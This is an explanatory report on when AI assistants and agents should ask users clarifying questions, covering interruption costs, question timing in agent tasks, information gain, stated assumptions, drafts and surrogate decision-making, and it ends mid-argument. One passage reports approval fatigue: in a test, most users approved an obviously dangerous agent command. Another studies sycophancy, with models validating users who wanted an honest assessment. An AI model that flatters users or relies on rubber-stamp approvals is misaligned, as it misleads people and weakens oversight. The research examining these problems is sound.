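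Protecting children is probably the clearest case for acting on an inferred attribute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and self-harm when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18". Age is relevant to these subjects, and wrongly restricting an adult usually does less harm than exposing a child, though the adult still needs a way to correct the mistake. Yan and colleagues caution that removing the age signal from a model could remove useful protection along with the stereotypes.

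### Whether asking avoids the problem

An assistant can avoid stereotyping by asking about the preference directly. In the flight example, asking which group a traveller belongs to raises the share of correct bookings from 50% to 55%, a gain worth 0.05L. Asking which flight they want raises it to 100%, a gain worth 0.5L. The second question is also less intrusive, and once the traveller has answered it, knowing their group doesn't make the booking any more accurate.

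An assistant that asks instead of guessing can still stereotype users if it chooses its questions based on a cue such as a name. For example, it might ask "Would you like to be near a Black community?" only when a user's name suggests that they are Black. Offering users different options based on such cues has the same effect, since people tend to choose from what they see. The question "What matters to you in a neighbourhood?" works for everyone and lets users decide whether their identity is relevant.

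Asking everyone an open question puts more work on users with less common needs, who have to explain them each time, while users whom the default suits can answer briefly or not at all. An assistant can reduce that repetition by remembering users' stated preferences, such as wanting to live near a particular church, without storing a guess about their race or religion.

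## What a question costs the person asked

In the flight example, the cost of asking was set at 1. A real question can burden the user in several ways. Suppose an assistant asks whether the user wants to arrive the evening before the conference.

- The user spends time reading the question, working out the answer and typing it.
- If they have turned to other work, they lose their concentration and have to get it back.
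- The assistant may do nothing until they reply, and the fare may go up while it waits.
- The answer may reveal something private, such as a custody arrangement that rules out evenings away.
- After many such questions, the user may start answering without reading them.

The time it takes to answer is usually the smallest burden a question places on the person asked. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people answered short two-option questions while choosing things like earbuds or a hotel, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

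Zheng and colleagues summarise earlier research on search engines, which found that good clarifying questions encouraged people to explore a topic in depth and helped them find what they needed, while poor ones made their searches worse. The proof that information never hurts applies to the assistant, which can ignore a useless answer, but the user has already spent time on the question and may have followed it in the wrong direction.

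### Broken concentration

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) describes an experiment in which 48 people, most of them German students, played a personnel manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. The questions in one of these batches were about personnel, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and those in the other were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

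| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

When the supervisor kept interrupting, participants worked faster and made no more mistakes, but felt more stressed and frustrated. Their task times don't include the time they spent on the supervisor's questions. At one question every two minutes, they would have answered about ten per batch, so if each took more than about 15 seconds, they finished later than they would have without interruptions.

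In this experiment, questions on the same topic as the person's current work were just as disruptive as the others, although office workers in an earlier field study had said that such interruptions helped them. An assistant therefore can't assume that a relevant question is harmless. A question about the specific email someone is writing might do less harm, but the experiment did not test that.

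*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports the opposite pattern, in which interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress. Interruptions may slow people down or strain them, depending on the work and on how hard they try to catch up.

Timing makes a large difference. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people main tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four numbers or filling in a form, and side tasks, such as choosing a headline for a news story. For half the participants, the side task covered the screen in the middle of a main task. The other half got the same side tasks between main tasks.

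People interrupted by a side task in the middle of a main task took 3% longer to fill in forms and 24% longer to add numbers than they did on similar tasks without a side task. Side tasks did not slow down the other group, who got them between main tasks. The interrupted group made about twice as many errors as the other group, were 31% to 106% more annoyed depending on the task, and had about twice the increase in anxiety. The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on errors, annoyance and anxiety, because the two groups' overall times did not differ measurably.

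People in the interrupted group made just as many extra errors on tasks they finished without a side task as on tasks that were broken up. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding back some attention for the next interruption. An assistant that might ask a question at any moment could therefore burden users even when it isn't asking anything.

Outside the laboratory, the delays are much longer. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After responding to an email or chat alert, the employees spent an average of eight to ten minutes on the message and whatever else caught their attention. They then took another 11 to 17 minutes to fully resume what they had been doing. In 27% of cases, more than two hours passed before they returned to the window they had been using.

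These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical alert, because a few long absences pull them up and some people would have stopped to check their email anyway. But the study shows why a question that takes 20 seconds to answer can keep someone from their work for 15 minutes. People returned to a window sooner when they could still see most of it.

### What carries over to an assistant

A question in a chat differs from the phone calls, pop-up tasks and email alerts that these studies tested. Someone who has just typed "Book me a flight to London" is waiting for a reply and still thinking about the trip. A question at that moment resembles a side task given between main tasks, and those side tasks did little harm. The user can also leave the question on the screen for a while, whereas participants in both experiments had to respond at once.

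The results apply much better to an agent that works in the background, because the user may be in the middle of a spreadsheet when it asks about the hotel 20 minutes later. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found in *Notification, Disruption, and Memory* that instant messages were especially disruptive when people were scanning quickly for something. A background agent would do well to collect its questions and ask them when the user finishes what they are doing. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, waiting a few seconds was often enough.

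### When to ask during a long task

An agent can hold a question back without delaying the job only if it has other useful work to do in the meantime. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Suppose a user starts a two-hour job and goes out for an hour, and the agent stops with a question after five minutes. Even if the user takes only ten seconds to answer on returning, the job finishes 55 minutes late.

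If the agent guesses and carries on, it may have to redo the work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models this as a limit on the value of the missing information. Let V be its value at the start, and C the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If the agent can't undo those actions, the information is now worth at most V(1 − C). An agent that has based 60% of its actions on a guess can then recover at most 40% of the original value.

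To measure the effect, the researchers gave agents 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information, and supplied that piece at different points. The agents could not ask questions, so only the timing varied. They ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, for some tasks, DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing piece was the goal of the task or an input, such as which data to use. The tool tasks took 6 to 20 actions, and the code repairs took up to 121.

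| When the agent got the information | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal after the first third hardly helped. Learning the inputs stayed useful for longer, perhaps because agents could find some of them by looking around. According to the paper's abstract, information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. The results on tool tasks partly support this, mainly for inputs, but those on code repairs contradict it. Even agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a repair did far better than those that never learned it.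 The midpoint limit assumes that actions can't be undone, which probably isn't true of code because it is easy to change.

Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so gaps of a few points mean little. Timing made no clear difference in a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, which were so hard that agents with full information solved at most 29%. In separate sessions on those tasks, when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask questions, they asked the first one about halfway through on average.

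Asking about the goal right after the request suits both the agent and the user, because the agent has not yet built on a wrong guess and the user is still at the keyboard. Other questions only come up during the work, such as when an agent finds two conferences with the same name. The agent then has to weigh interrupting the user against possibly having to redo work. The case for asking is much stronger if the next step is buying a ticket rather than editing a draft, since a purchase is harder to undo.

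### How people stop reading

Each question can also make the next one less useful, because people who click "approve" too often may stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

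A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic tested attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

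The testers were not risking their own files, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, which it has since done. People late in a long session may simply have been tired. Even so, these catch rates are bad for anyone who relies on frequent approvals. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those, they read about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. At 5%, they read 20,000.

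When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people still read requests that are infrequent and clearly about what they want. An agent that asks whether it may open each airline's website uses up attention that the user will need when it asks whether to buy the ticket.

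### Fewer checks after a good question

Even two useful questions can make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people recruited online. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, fitting a smart lock, planning a New York trip, renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, and each part stated a requirement and left a preference open. For example, one part of the lock decision required installation within a week but left open whether to fit the lock oneself or have someone else do it.

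Half the participants got an answer straight away. For the other half, the assistant first asked about two of the three open preferences and then followed their replies. All the answers came from paragraphs written in advance, about 200 words in total. Of the three answers each person saw, one met every requirement and two broke one requirement each. One flawed answer respected a participant's wish to fit the lock themselves but had it delivered in two weeks. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could spot the mistake by checking the answer against them.

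| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Accepted unchanged, all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, flawed answers | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
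| Named the mistake in a flawed answer (not significant) | 38% | 30% |
| Said later that they had noticed it (not significant) | 50% | 40% |

The last two differences could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that questions made people worse at detecting errors. Trust ratings and use of the linked sources did not differ significantly either. The clear changes were in how long people looked and how readily they accepted what they saw.

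Acceptance rose by about as much for correct answers as for flawed ones, so people told the two apart about equally well in both groups. Whether the change is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two answers in three were flawed. If only five in 100 were flawed in practice, the questions would lead users to accept about 14 more correct answers and 0.65 more flawed ones per 100 answers. Users would be better off unless accepting a flawed answer was more than about 22 times as bad as asking for an unnecessary change. It probably isn't that bad for restaurant suggestions, but it might be for a non-refundable ticket.

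In the group that answered questions, people accepted the assistant's answer 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about. When it was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted the answer 43% of the time and named the mistake 37% of the time. Both differences were significant.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have felt that installation was settled once they had discussed how to install the lock, or they may have seen their own choice in the paragraph and read no further. The experiment can't separate the two, because the parts the assistant asked about were also the ones it had tailored. Either way, an assistant should check its work most carefully in the parts it asked about, since users are least likely to catch a mistake there. For example, a traveller who has just told the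 assistant to book the evening flight may not notice that it lands at the wrong airport.

### Private facts

Some questions take only a second to answer but are unwelcome because the answer is private. An assistant booking a trip might ask "Why do you have to be back by Friday?", and the reason could be a hospital appointment, a court date or a job interview with a competitor. Declining to answer can be revealing too, and an assistant with memory may keep the answer long after the trip. The user loses this privacy even if the booking turns out perfectly.

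The low effort ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence about questions that ask for personal information, because few people would mind revealing how they would fit a lock. An assistant can limit how much users have to reveal by asking only for what its next action depends on. To book a return flight, for example, it needs to know that the user must be home by Friday, but not why.

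### When the question creates the preference

The user may not have an answer to give yet. Paul Slovic's "The Construction of Preference" (1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked, and that the way they are asked influences the preference they form.

In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. If people had been reporting a preference they already held, both methods should have ranked the bets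 the same way.

When an assistant asks a traveller for their budget, they may say £200 because it is a round number, then happily pick a £260 direct flight when they see it beside a £200 fare. If the assistant treats £200 as a firm limit and never shows the direct flight, the answer is worse than no answer. It does more damage if the assistant also saves that limit for later trips.

Zheng and colleagues' data suggest that weak preferences are common, though the study was not about this. When participants got no questions, the program picked one of two options at random for each of the three open preferences, so it would match all three of a person's preferences only one time in eight. Yet these participants asked for a change for reasons of taste in just 19% of cases. Most of them either did not mind which option they got or did not think it worth writing a request. When participants were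 asked questions, the figure was 11%. The questions could have revealed preferences people already had, or led them to form preferences that the program then satisfied. The decisions were imaginary, and people might care more about real ones.

If the user had no preference before the question, the answer is worth less than the decision rule assumes, because either option would have suited them. They also had to make a decision they could have left to the assistant. Sometimes asking is still worthwhile. For example, someone who has never thought about staying in London for the weekend may be glad the assistant raised it.

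### Estimating the cost for one person

*Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) describes a Microsoft system that estimates the cost of interrupting someone in dollars. It infers what the person is doing from their typing, calendar and the sound of nearby conversation. Users say in advance how much they would pay to avoid each kind of interruption in each situation. The expected cost of interruption i is Σ p(Aⱼ | E) u(i, Aⱼ), where p(Aⱼ | E) is the probability of situation Aⱼ given the evidence E, and u(i, Aⱼ) is the amount the user would pay. For example, if a user would pay $0.10 to avoid an interruption during light work and $2 while concentrating, and the probabilities of those situations are 70% and 30%, the expected cost is $0.67.

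The same question can therefore burden the same person much more at one moment than at another. If the burden rose from 1 to 8, the question about the non-refundable flight would no longer be clearly worth asking when the assistant is 80% confident in its guess.

Questions also burden some people more than others. In the email experiment, Mark and colleagues found that people who were more open to new experiences got through interrupted work faster. People with a strong need for structure were also faster, which surprised the researchers. Together the two traits explained only about 14% of the variation, so an assistant would not learn much from a personality test. Practical circumstances may matter more. Typing a reply is harder on a phone, in a second language or with a motor impairment.

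The obvious alternative is to learn from each user. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that occasionally asks people how interruptible they are and uses the answers to build a personal model. These questions also interrupt people, so the system has to stop asking at some point. An assistant could also watch what users do, such as how often they skip its questions or reply "whatever you think". A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the user may have been annoyed, busy or away.

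People probably underestimate how much interruptions disrupt them. Iqbal and Horvitz found that office workers felt in control of when they switched tasks but were largely unaware of how much time they then lost. Asking people to put a dollar value on an interruption also has the weaknesses Slovic described in pricing questions. In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (2006), Iqbal and Bailey instead measured how long people took to resume their work and tested how well the structure of the task predicted that time. Resumption time measures lost concentration better than a survey does, but it doesn't account for stress, privacy or the habit of clicking "approve". An assistant will have to estimate those separately, and it may have little evidence about privacy beyond which questions a user has declined to answer before.

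## Choosing between a question, a stated assumption and a draft

An assistant that decides to involve the user can either ask one of many possible questions or do some of the work and let the user react to it.

### Picking a question whose answer matters

An assistant can compare candidate questions by simulating the answers, as in the method of Dong and colleagues, and should prefer the one whose answers would improve the result most. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model read a summary of what the user might want and then write five candidates. Careful calculation can't make up for poor candidates, because the assistant can only choose from the questions it generated.

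Many systems instead choose the question with the highest information gain, or expected reduction in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), in bits. The information gain of a question is IG(q) = H(b) − Σ p(y)H(b_y). This formula resembles the one for the value of information, but it measures how much more certain the assistant becomes rather than how much its best action improves.

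Suppose an assistant is about to buy the non-refundable ticket to London and could ask any of three questions.

| Question | Chance of each answer | Information gain | Loss from a wrong guess | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the eight conference talks interests you most? | 12.5% each | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Aisle or window? | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evening before or that morning? | 80%, 20% | 0.72 bits | 40 | 8 |

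Ranking the questions by information gain puts them in the reverse order of their value. If the burden of answering subtracts 1 from each question's value to the user, only the one about arrival time is worth asking.

De Lima and Yang (2026) give a similar example about recruitment in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*. Asking whether a candidate would relocate and asking whether they prefer coffee to tea can each provide one bit of information, but only the answer about relocation is likely to interest a recruiter.

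Some newer methods avoid part of the problem. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models respond to the request before and after each simulated answer, and picks the question that most reduces the variety of their responses. A method like this would ignore the question about talks, since the assistant would buy the same ticket whatever the user said. But it could still prefer the question about seats to the one about arrival, because it doesn't measure how much each difference matters. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), the model is given the information gain of each question, but it learns whether asking is worthwhile from the final reward minus a penalty for each question.

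### Early experiments with questions

Ranking questions by the usefulness of their answers is an older idea. Rao and Daumé III (2018) trained a model to do this in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, using about 77,000 posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people often ask for missing details before they help.

Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, measured how much one good question could improve a web search. Their dataset, Qulac, covers 198 search topics with 762 different things a user might mean by them, and more than 10,000 pairs of questions and answers from paid workers. Someone who searches for "dinosaur", for example, could want any of several kinds of page. When the researchers picked the best question in hindsight, the share of searches with a relevant top result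 rose from 19% to 50%, an increase of 158%. (The abstract says over 170%, which matches the result for a different measure.)

A real system has to choose a question before the user answers. In the main comparison of methods, the top result was relevant in 18% of cases without a question, 27% with a question from the trained selector, 38% with the best question, and 15% with the worst. The trained selector improved results for 45% of the things users might mean and made them worse for 19%. In one failure, a user who wanted to know how heat affects dogs was offered advice on caring for a dog in hot weather. The user replied that they wanted to know what happens when a dog is too hot, and the search results got worse, probably because the relevant pages used different words.

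*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of asking about preferences in a study of 388 people. For up to five minutes, GPT-4 asked each person open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up test cases, such as an article the person might like. It then predicted their decisions about which articles to read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept.

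In 6 of 10 comparisons, these methods, called GATE, predicted people's decisions better than descriptions those people had written of their preferences. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, though the difference was not significant for the ethics of stealing bread. People generally found answering yes-or-no questions and judging test cases less demanding than writing a description. Test cases can also reveal when people have misstated their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

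### When nobody can list the answers

A request for an "interesting" article or an "original" essay is harder to clarify than a request for a flight, because there is no fixed list of things the user might mean. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call such descriptions "soft" and measure softness by how many valid interpretations a description allows. They found that people broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer, and interpreted those descriptions in more ways.

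Holter and colleagues' system, AttriFy, estimates the softness of a user's description to decide whether to ask more or to turn the description into a program that scores each text. If "original" could refer to an essay's ideas, style or structure, AttriFy proposes refinements based on the texts. The user can inspect the scores and reject an interpretation. Holter and colleagues compared AttriFy with an ordinary language model in an exploratory study of 32 people, but the study was too small to establish how much the softness estimate helps.

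Softness has the same weakness as information gain. A description can have many interpretations that all lead to the same choice. A "comfortable" flight might mean more legroom, a quieter cabin or no change of planes. If one flight is best on all three, the assistant doesn't need to ask.

An assistant sometimes asks questions with no particular decision to improve, such as when it interviews someone about their career. De Lima and Yang note that a fixed list of questions would miss discoveries like a candidate having worked at NASA. They tested how 11 open-weight models judge what is worth pursuing in such cases, using 142 short arguments and 71 debate topics. The models agreed when an argument clearly belonged to a topic but often disagreed otherwise, with most correlations between pairs of models between 0.2 and 0.6. This suggests that if developers let the model choose the question, changing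 the model may change what users get asked, though the study used debate arguments rather than user preferences.

### Stating an assumption

Stating an assumption is better than asking a question when the guess is probably right, the user is likely to read it, and correcting it is easy. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure about the evening flight, puts a non-refundable fare on hold, and tells the user what it assumed. Count the effort of reading the note as a loss of 0.1 and the effort of correcting it as a loss of 1. If nine in ten users would notice a wrong assumption and the rest would lose 40, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40) = 1.08, slightly more than the loss from asking. With the flexible ticket, where an unnoticed mistake means a loss of 3, the expected loss is only 0.34.

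The result depends heavily on whether people read the note. If only half of users notice a wrong assumption about the non-refundable fare, the expected cost rises to 4.2. The actual share may be even lower, since at most 38% of participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment could name the mistake in a flawed answer.

An assistant also has to recognise its own assumptions before it can state them. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, studied this in code. Asked for a login system, a model may silently choose an outdated way to protect passwords and store sessions where a restart erases them. The code would run and might pass its tests. AssumptionMiner lists such choices beside the code. If the developer changes one, the tool rewrites only the lines it identifies as depending on that choice. Wu argues that this is more specific than asking in advance, because the list shows what the model actually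 decided, while a question can only cover what might matter.

Wu's benchmark has 180 tasks with an average of 3.8 assumptions each. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented assumptions, the best open-source setup reached 0.66 at identifying the exact design decision. Some important assumptions would therefore stay hidden. But a developer given a complete list, with four notes for every short function, may skip the one about passwords. Security assumptions appeared in only 3% of tasks, so the tool should list them first.

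### Research agents that fill gaps themselves

Wen and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to guess what a research question means. Three junior researchers put their own questions to DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, and rewrote each question until they were satisfied. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. The first query lacked scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these 176 pairs, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as its format or what to compare, in 33%.

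The team then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions, a procedure they call UNDERSPEC-DR. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report against the requirements of the complete question. The table gives average scores out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench, one of the three sets of questions. Not every question contained every kind of detail, so the questions covered differ slightly from row to row.

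| Version of the question | DR Tulu | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5.4 with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.7 | 43.1 | 39.1 |
| Preferences removed | 44.1 | 42.3 | 38.7 |
| Scope removed | 40.7 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
| Technical terms made vague | 35.8 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| All of these | 25.8 | 25.9 | 21.4 |

Removing scope or technical terms lowered scores more than removing preferences did. Models may already be good at guessing format preferences, as Yang and colleagues found, or the scoring may not have been very sensitive to them. On another set, ResearchQA, scores were 8 to 11 points lower without preferences, but only 27 questions had preferences to remove.

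The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could easily miss the problem. One question asked about inhaling a drug called tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 83 to 42.

In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Even with all the details removed, this was true of 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions. In that condition, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%.

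When the agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. These runs lost more quality than the runs where the agent didn't notice in three of the four conditions (one for each kind of detail removed alone, and one with all of them removed). But the agents were probably more likely to state an assumption when the gap was serious, so this doesn't show that stating one makes a report worse. Suppose a mild gap lowers a report's score by 10 points and a serious one by 40, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If agents state an assumption for 10% of mild gaps and 50% of serious ones, and both kinds are equally common, the runs with assumptions lose 35 points on average and the others about 21.

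The test also left out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it. When DR Tulu was asked about "a fungus" instead of a named species, it said it was interpreting the question as covering two kinds of organism, and its score fell from 75 to 25. A real user could have replied with the name of the species. A fair test would give the same agent the same questions, randomly vary whether it states its assumptions, and let users respond. Agents may still do worse when they divide a report between several interpretations.

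### Assumptions about what the user is looking for

Models also make assumptions about why someone is asking. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models for their three most likely descriptions of a user, or for scores from 0 to 1 on statements such as "the user is seeking validation". For personal questions like "am I in the wrong?", "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of the user. The main models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have since been replaced.

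These assumptions were related to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A model tended to validate users more when it scored their need for emotional support higher. The researchers then found patterns in two Llama models' internal activations that matched the assumptions. Weakening the pattern for emotional support made the replies less validating, which suggests that the assumption, or something closely tied to it, influences the reply.

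An assistant that assumes a user wants reassurance is often wrong. Cheng and colleagues gave people statements written to seek reassurance indirectly. When people judged what the writer wanted from another person, 94% of responses were emotional support or reassurance, compared with 58% when they imagined asking an AI system. Only the AI version asked people to imagine asking for themselves, so the listener was not the only difference. But a further test that asked people to judge the writer's intent in both cases also found that they expected more information and practical help from AI. A model that learned from human conversations may therefore comfort people who wanted an assessment.

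Getting a model to write down its assumptions can be risky. Doing so sometimes made the next reply more sycophantic, and the written assumption may not be the one that affects the reply. *Social Priors* (2026) repeated the test and found that in an "antisocial" version of one model, the link between assumed emotional need and validation disappeared.

Little is known about how users react to seeing such assumptions. Cheng and colleagues suggest a dashboard where people could view and change them, but leave open how people would respond. "I've assumed you want reassurance" could easily sound condescending. Offering a choice, such as "I can give you my honest view or help you think it through", would avoid telling people how they feel. There is more evidence about questions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 91% of the participants who received questions rated them as relevant.

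### Showing drafts

Drafts are most useful when people can't describe what they want but will recognise it. In such cases, the assistant can learn even from a draft the user dislikes. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind when asked. They find a very emotional draft too much and a restrained one too distant, and from this they work out that they want an essay that is revealing but controlled.

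Kim and colleagues trained two small models to explore options while a user's wishes are vague and to refine the work once they become clear. In a study with 75 people doing writing tasks, these models improved satisfaction and shortened the work compared with other models. They also did better with simulated users, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers programmed those users so that they couldn't state a preference until a response had brought it up. Broad questions were therefore bound to do badly.

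When an assistant offers two drafts, they should differ in whatever it is most unsure about. A user can compare two opening paragraphs, one formal and one intimate, in less than a minute, but reading two complete essays could take longer than answering several questions. Drafts can also narrow what people consider, because someone who sees only two tones may never think of a third. If the user already knows the answer, such as which London they mean, a question is quicker.

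An assistant can also show a draft and a question together. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, which shows its current answer in one column and clarifying questions in the other. Users can see the answer they would get without giving more information, which should help them decide whether to give any.

### Questions the user can skip

A skippable question works well when only some users care about the answer. *Clarifying questions* describes how Glean's workplace assistant uses them. Before a substantial task, such as making a presentation, the assistant shows one to three questions, each with two to four options, space for another answer and a "Skip" button. If the user skips, it uses a reasonable default. It doesn't ask before a quick search, where a wrong answer takes seconds to fix.

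In the earlier calculation, asking about arrival time was not worthwhile for the flexible ticket, because the answer was worth 0.6 and the burden of the question was 1. Suppose users can skip the question, which reduces the burden to 0.2. If the 70% who are happy with the default evening flight skip it and the other 30%, including everyone who wants the morning flight, answer it, the average burden falls to 0.44 and the question becomes worth asking. But if half of those who want the morning flight also skip it, perhaps because they are in a hurry, the answer is worth only 0.3 and the average burden is 0.36, so the question is no longer worth asking.

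The assistant should show which default it will use if the user skips a question, so that skipping is an informed choice. It shouldn't save a skip as a preference or treat it as permission to buy something that can't be refunded.

### Doing the reversible part first

An assistant can often start with the work that every likely answer requires. It can search for both evening and morning flights before asking which the user wants, and put a fare on hold so that the price doesn't rise while it waits for a reply. It can write an email without sending it, or edit a copy of a file. This lets the assistant make progress while the user is away, which it couldn't do if it asked at the start and waited.

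The early work may also make the question unnecessary. If every morning flight has sold out, the assistant no longer needs to ask about arrival time. If the evening flight costs £150 more, the assistant can ask about that difference, which is easier to answer than a general question about budget. Automated methods still have difficulty planning such a sequence of work and questions. REVOIR, the method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, can't yet fully mix questions with partial work, and in the kitchen test it asked all its questions before making a physical plan.

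Asking is better when the first step only looks reversible. An assistant can delete a calendar invitation, but colleagues may already have rearranged their day around it. Reversible work can also go to waste if most of it depends on a guess. An agent that writes 20 pages about the wrong tonsil treatment can delete them, but the user has still waited for a report they can't use.

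## Whether a correct guess is enough

Under the rule that an assistant should ask only when the answer is worth the trouble of asking, an assistant that could predict every answer would never need to ask. Most people would be glad to have such an assistant choose their seats and hotels. But if it accepted a job offer for a user, she might be furious even if she had been about to accept it herself.

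Medical ethicists have argued about this kind of case for years, because doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want.

### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

Suppose a patient with advanced dementia gets pneumonia, and her doctors must decide whether to put her on a ventilator. Most people never write an advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would want if they lost the ability to decide, and existing directives often don't cover the situation. A relative then usually decides as the patient's surrogate. In many countries, the relative should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the relative would prefer another option or thinks another is best. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) splits it into a question of fact, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that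 others ought to act on the answer.

Relatives often misjudge what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a similar figure, a median of 71%, but includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were clearly more accurate.

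A high score may not mean that the surrogate knows the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates predicted 96% of patients' answers correctly, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have scored slightly higher.

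### The argument for a predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their background and the treatment they would want in various situations. A program would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

1. Doctors and relatives should treat a patient who can't decide as the patient would have chosen.
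2. Often the medical facts don't settle the choice and the patient left no clear instructions, so somebody has to predict it.
3. A more accurate prediction makes it more likely that the patient gets the treatment they would have chosen.
4. A predictor is more accurate than relatives, or soon will be.
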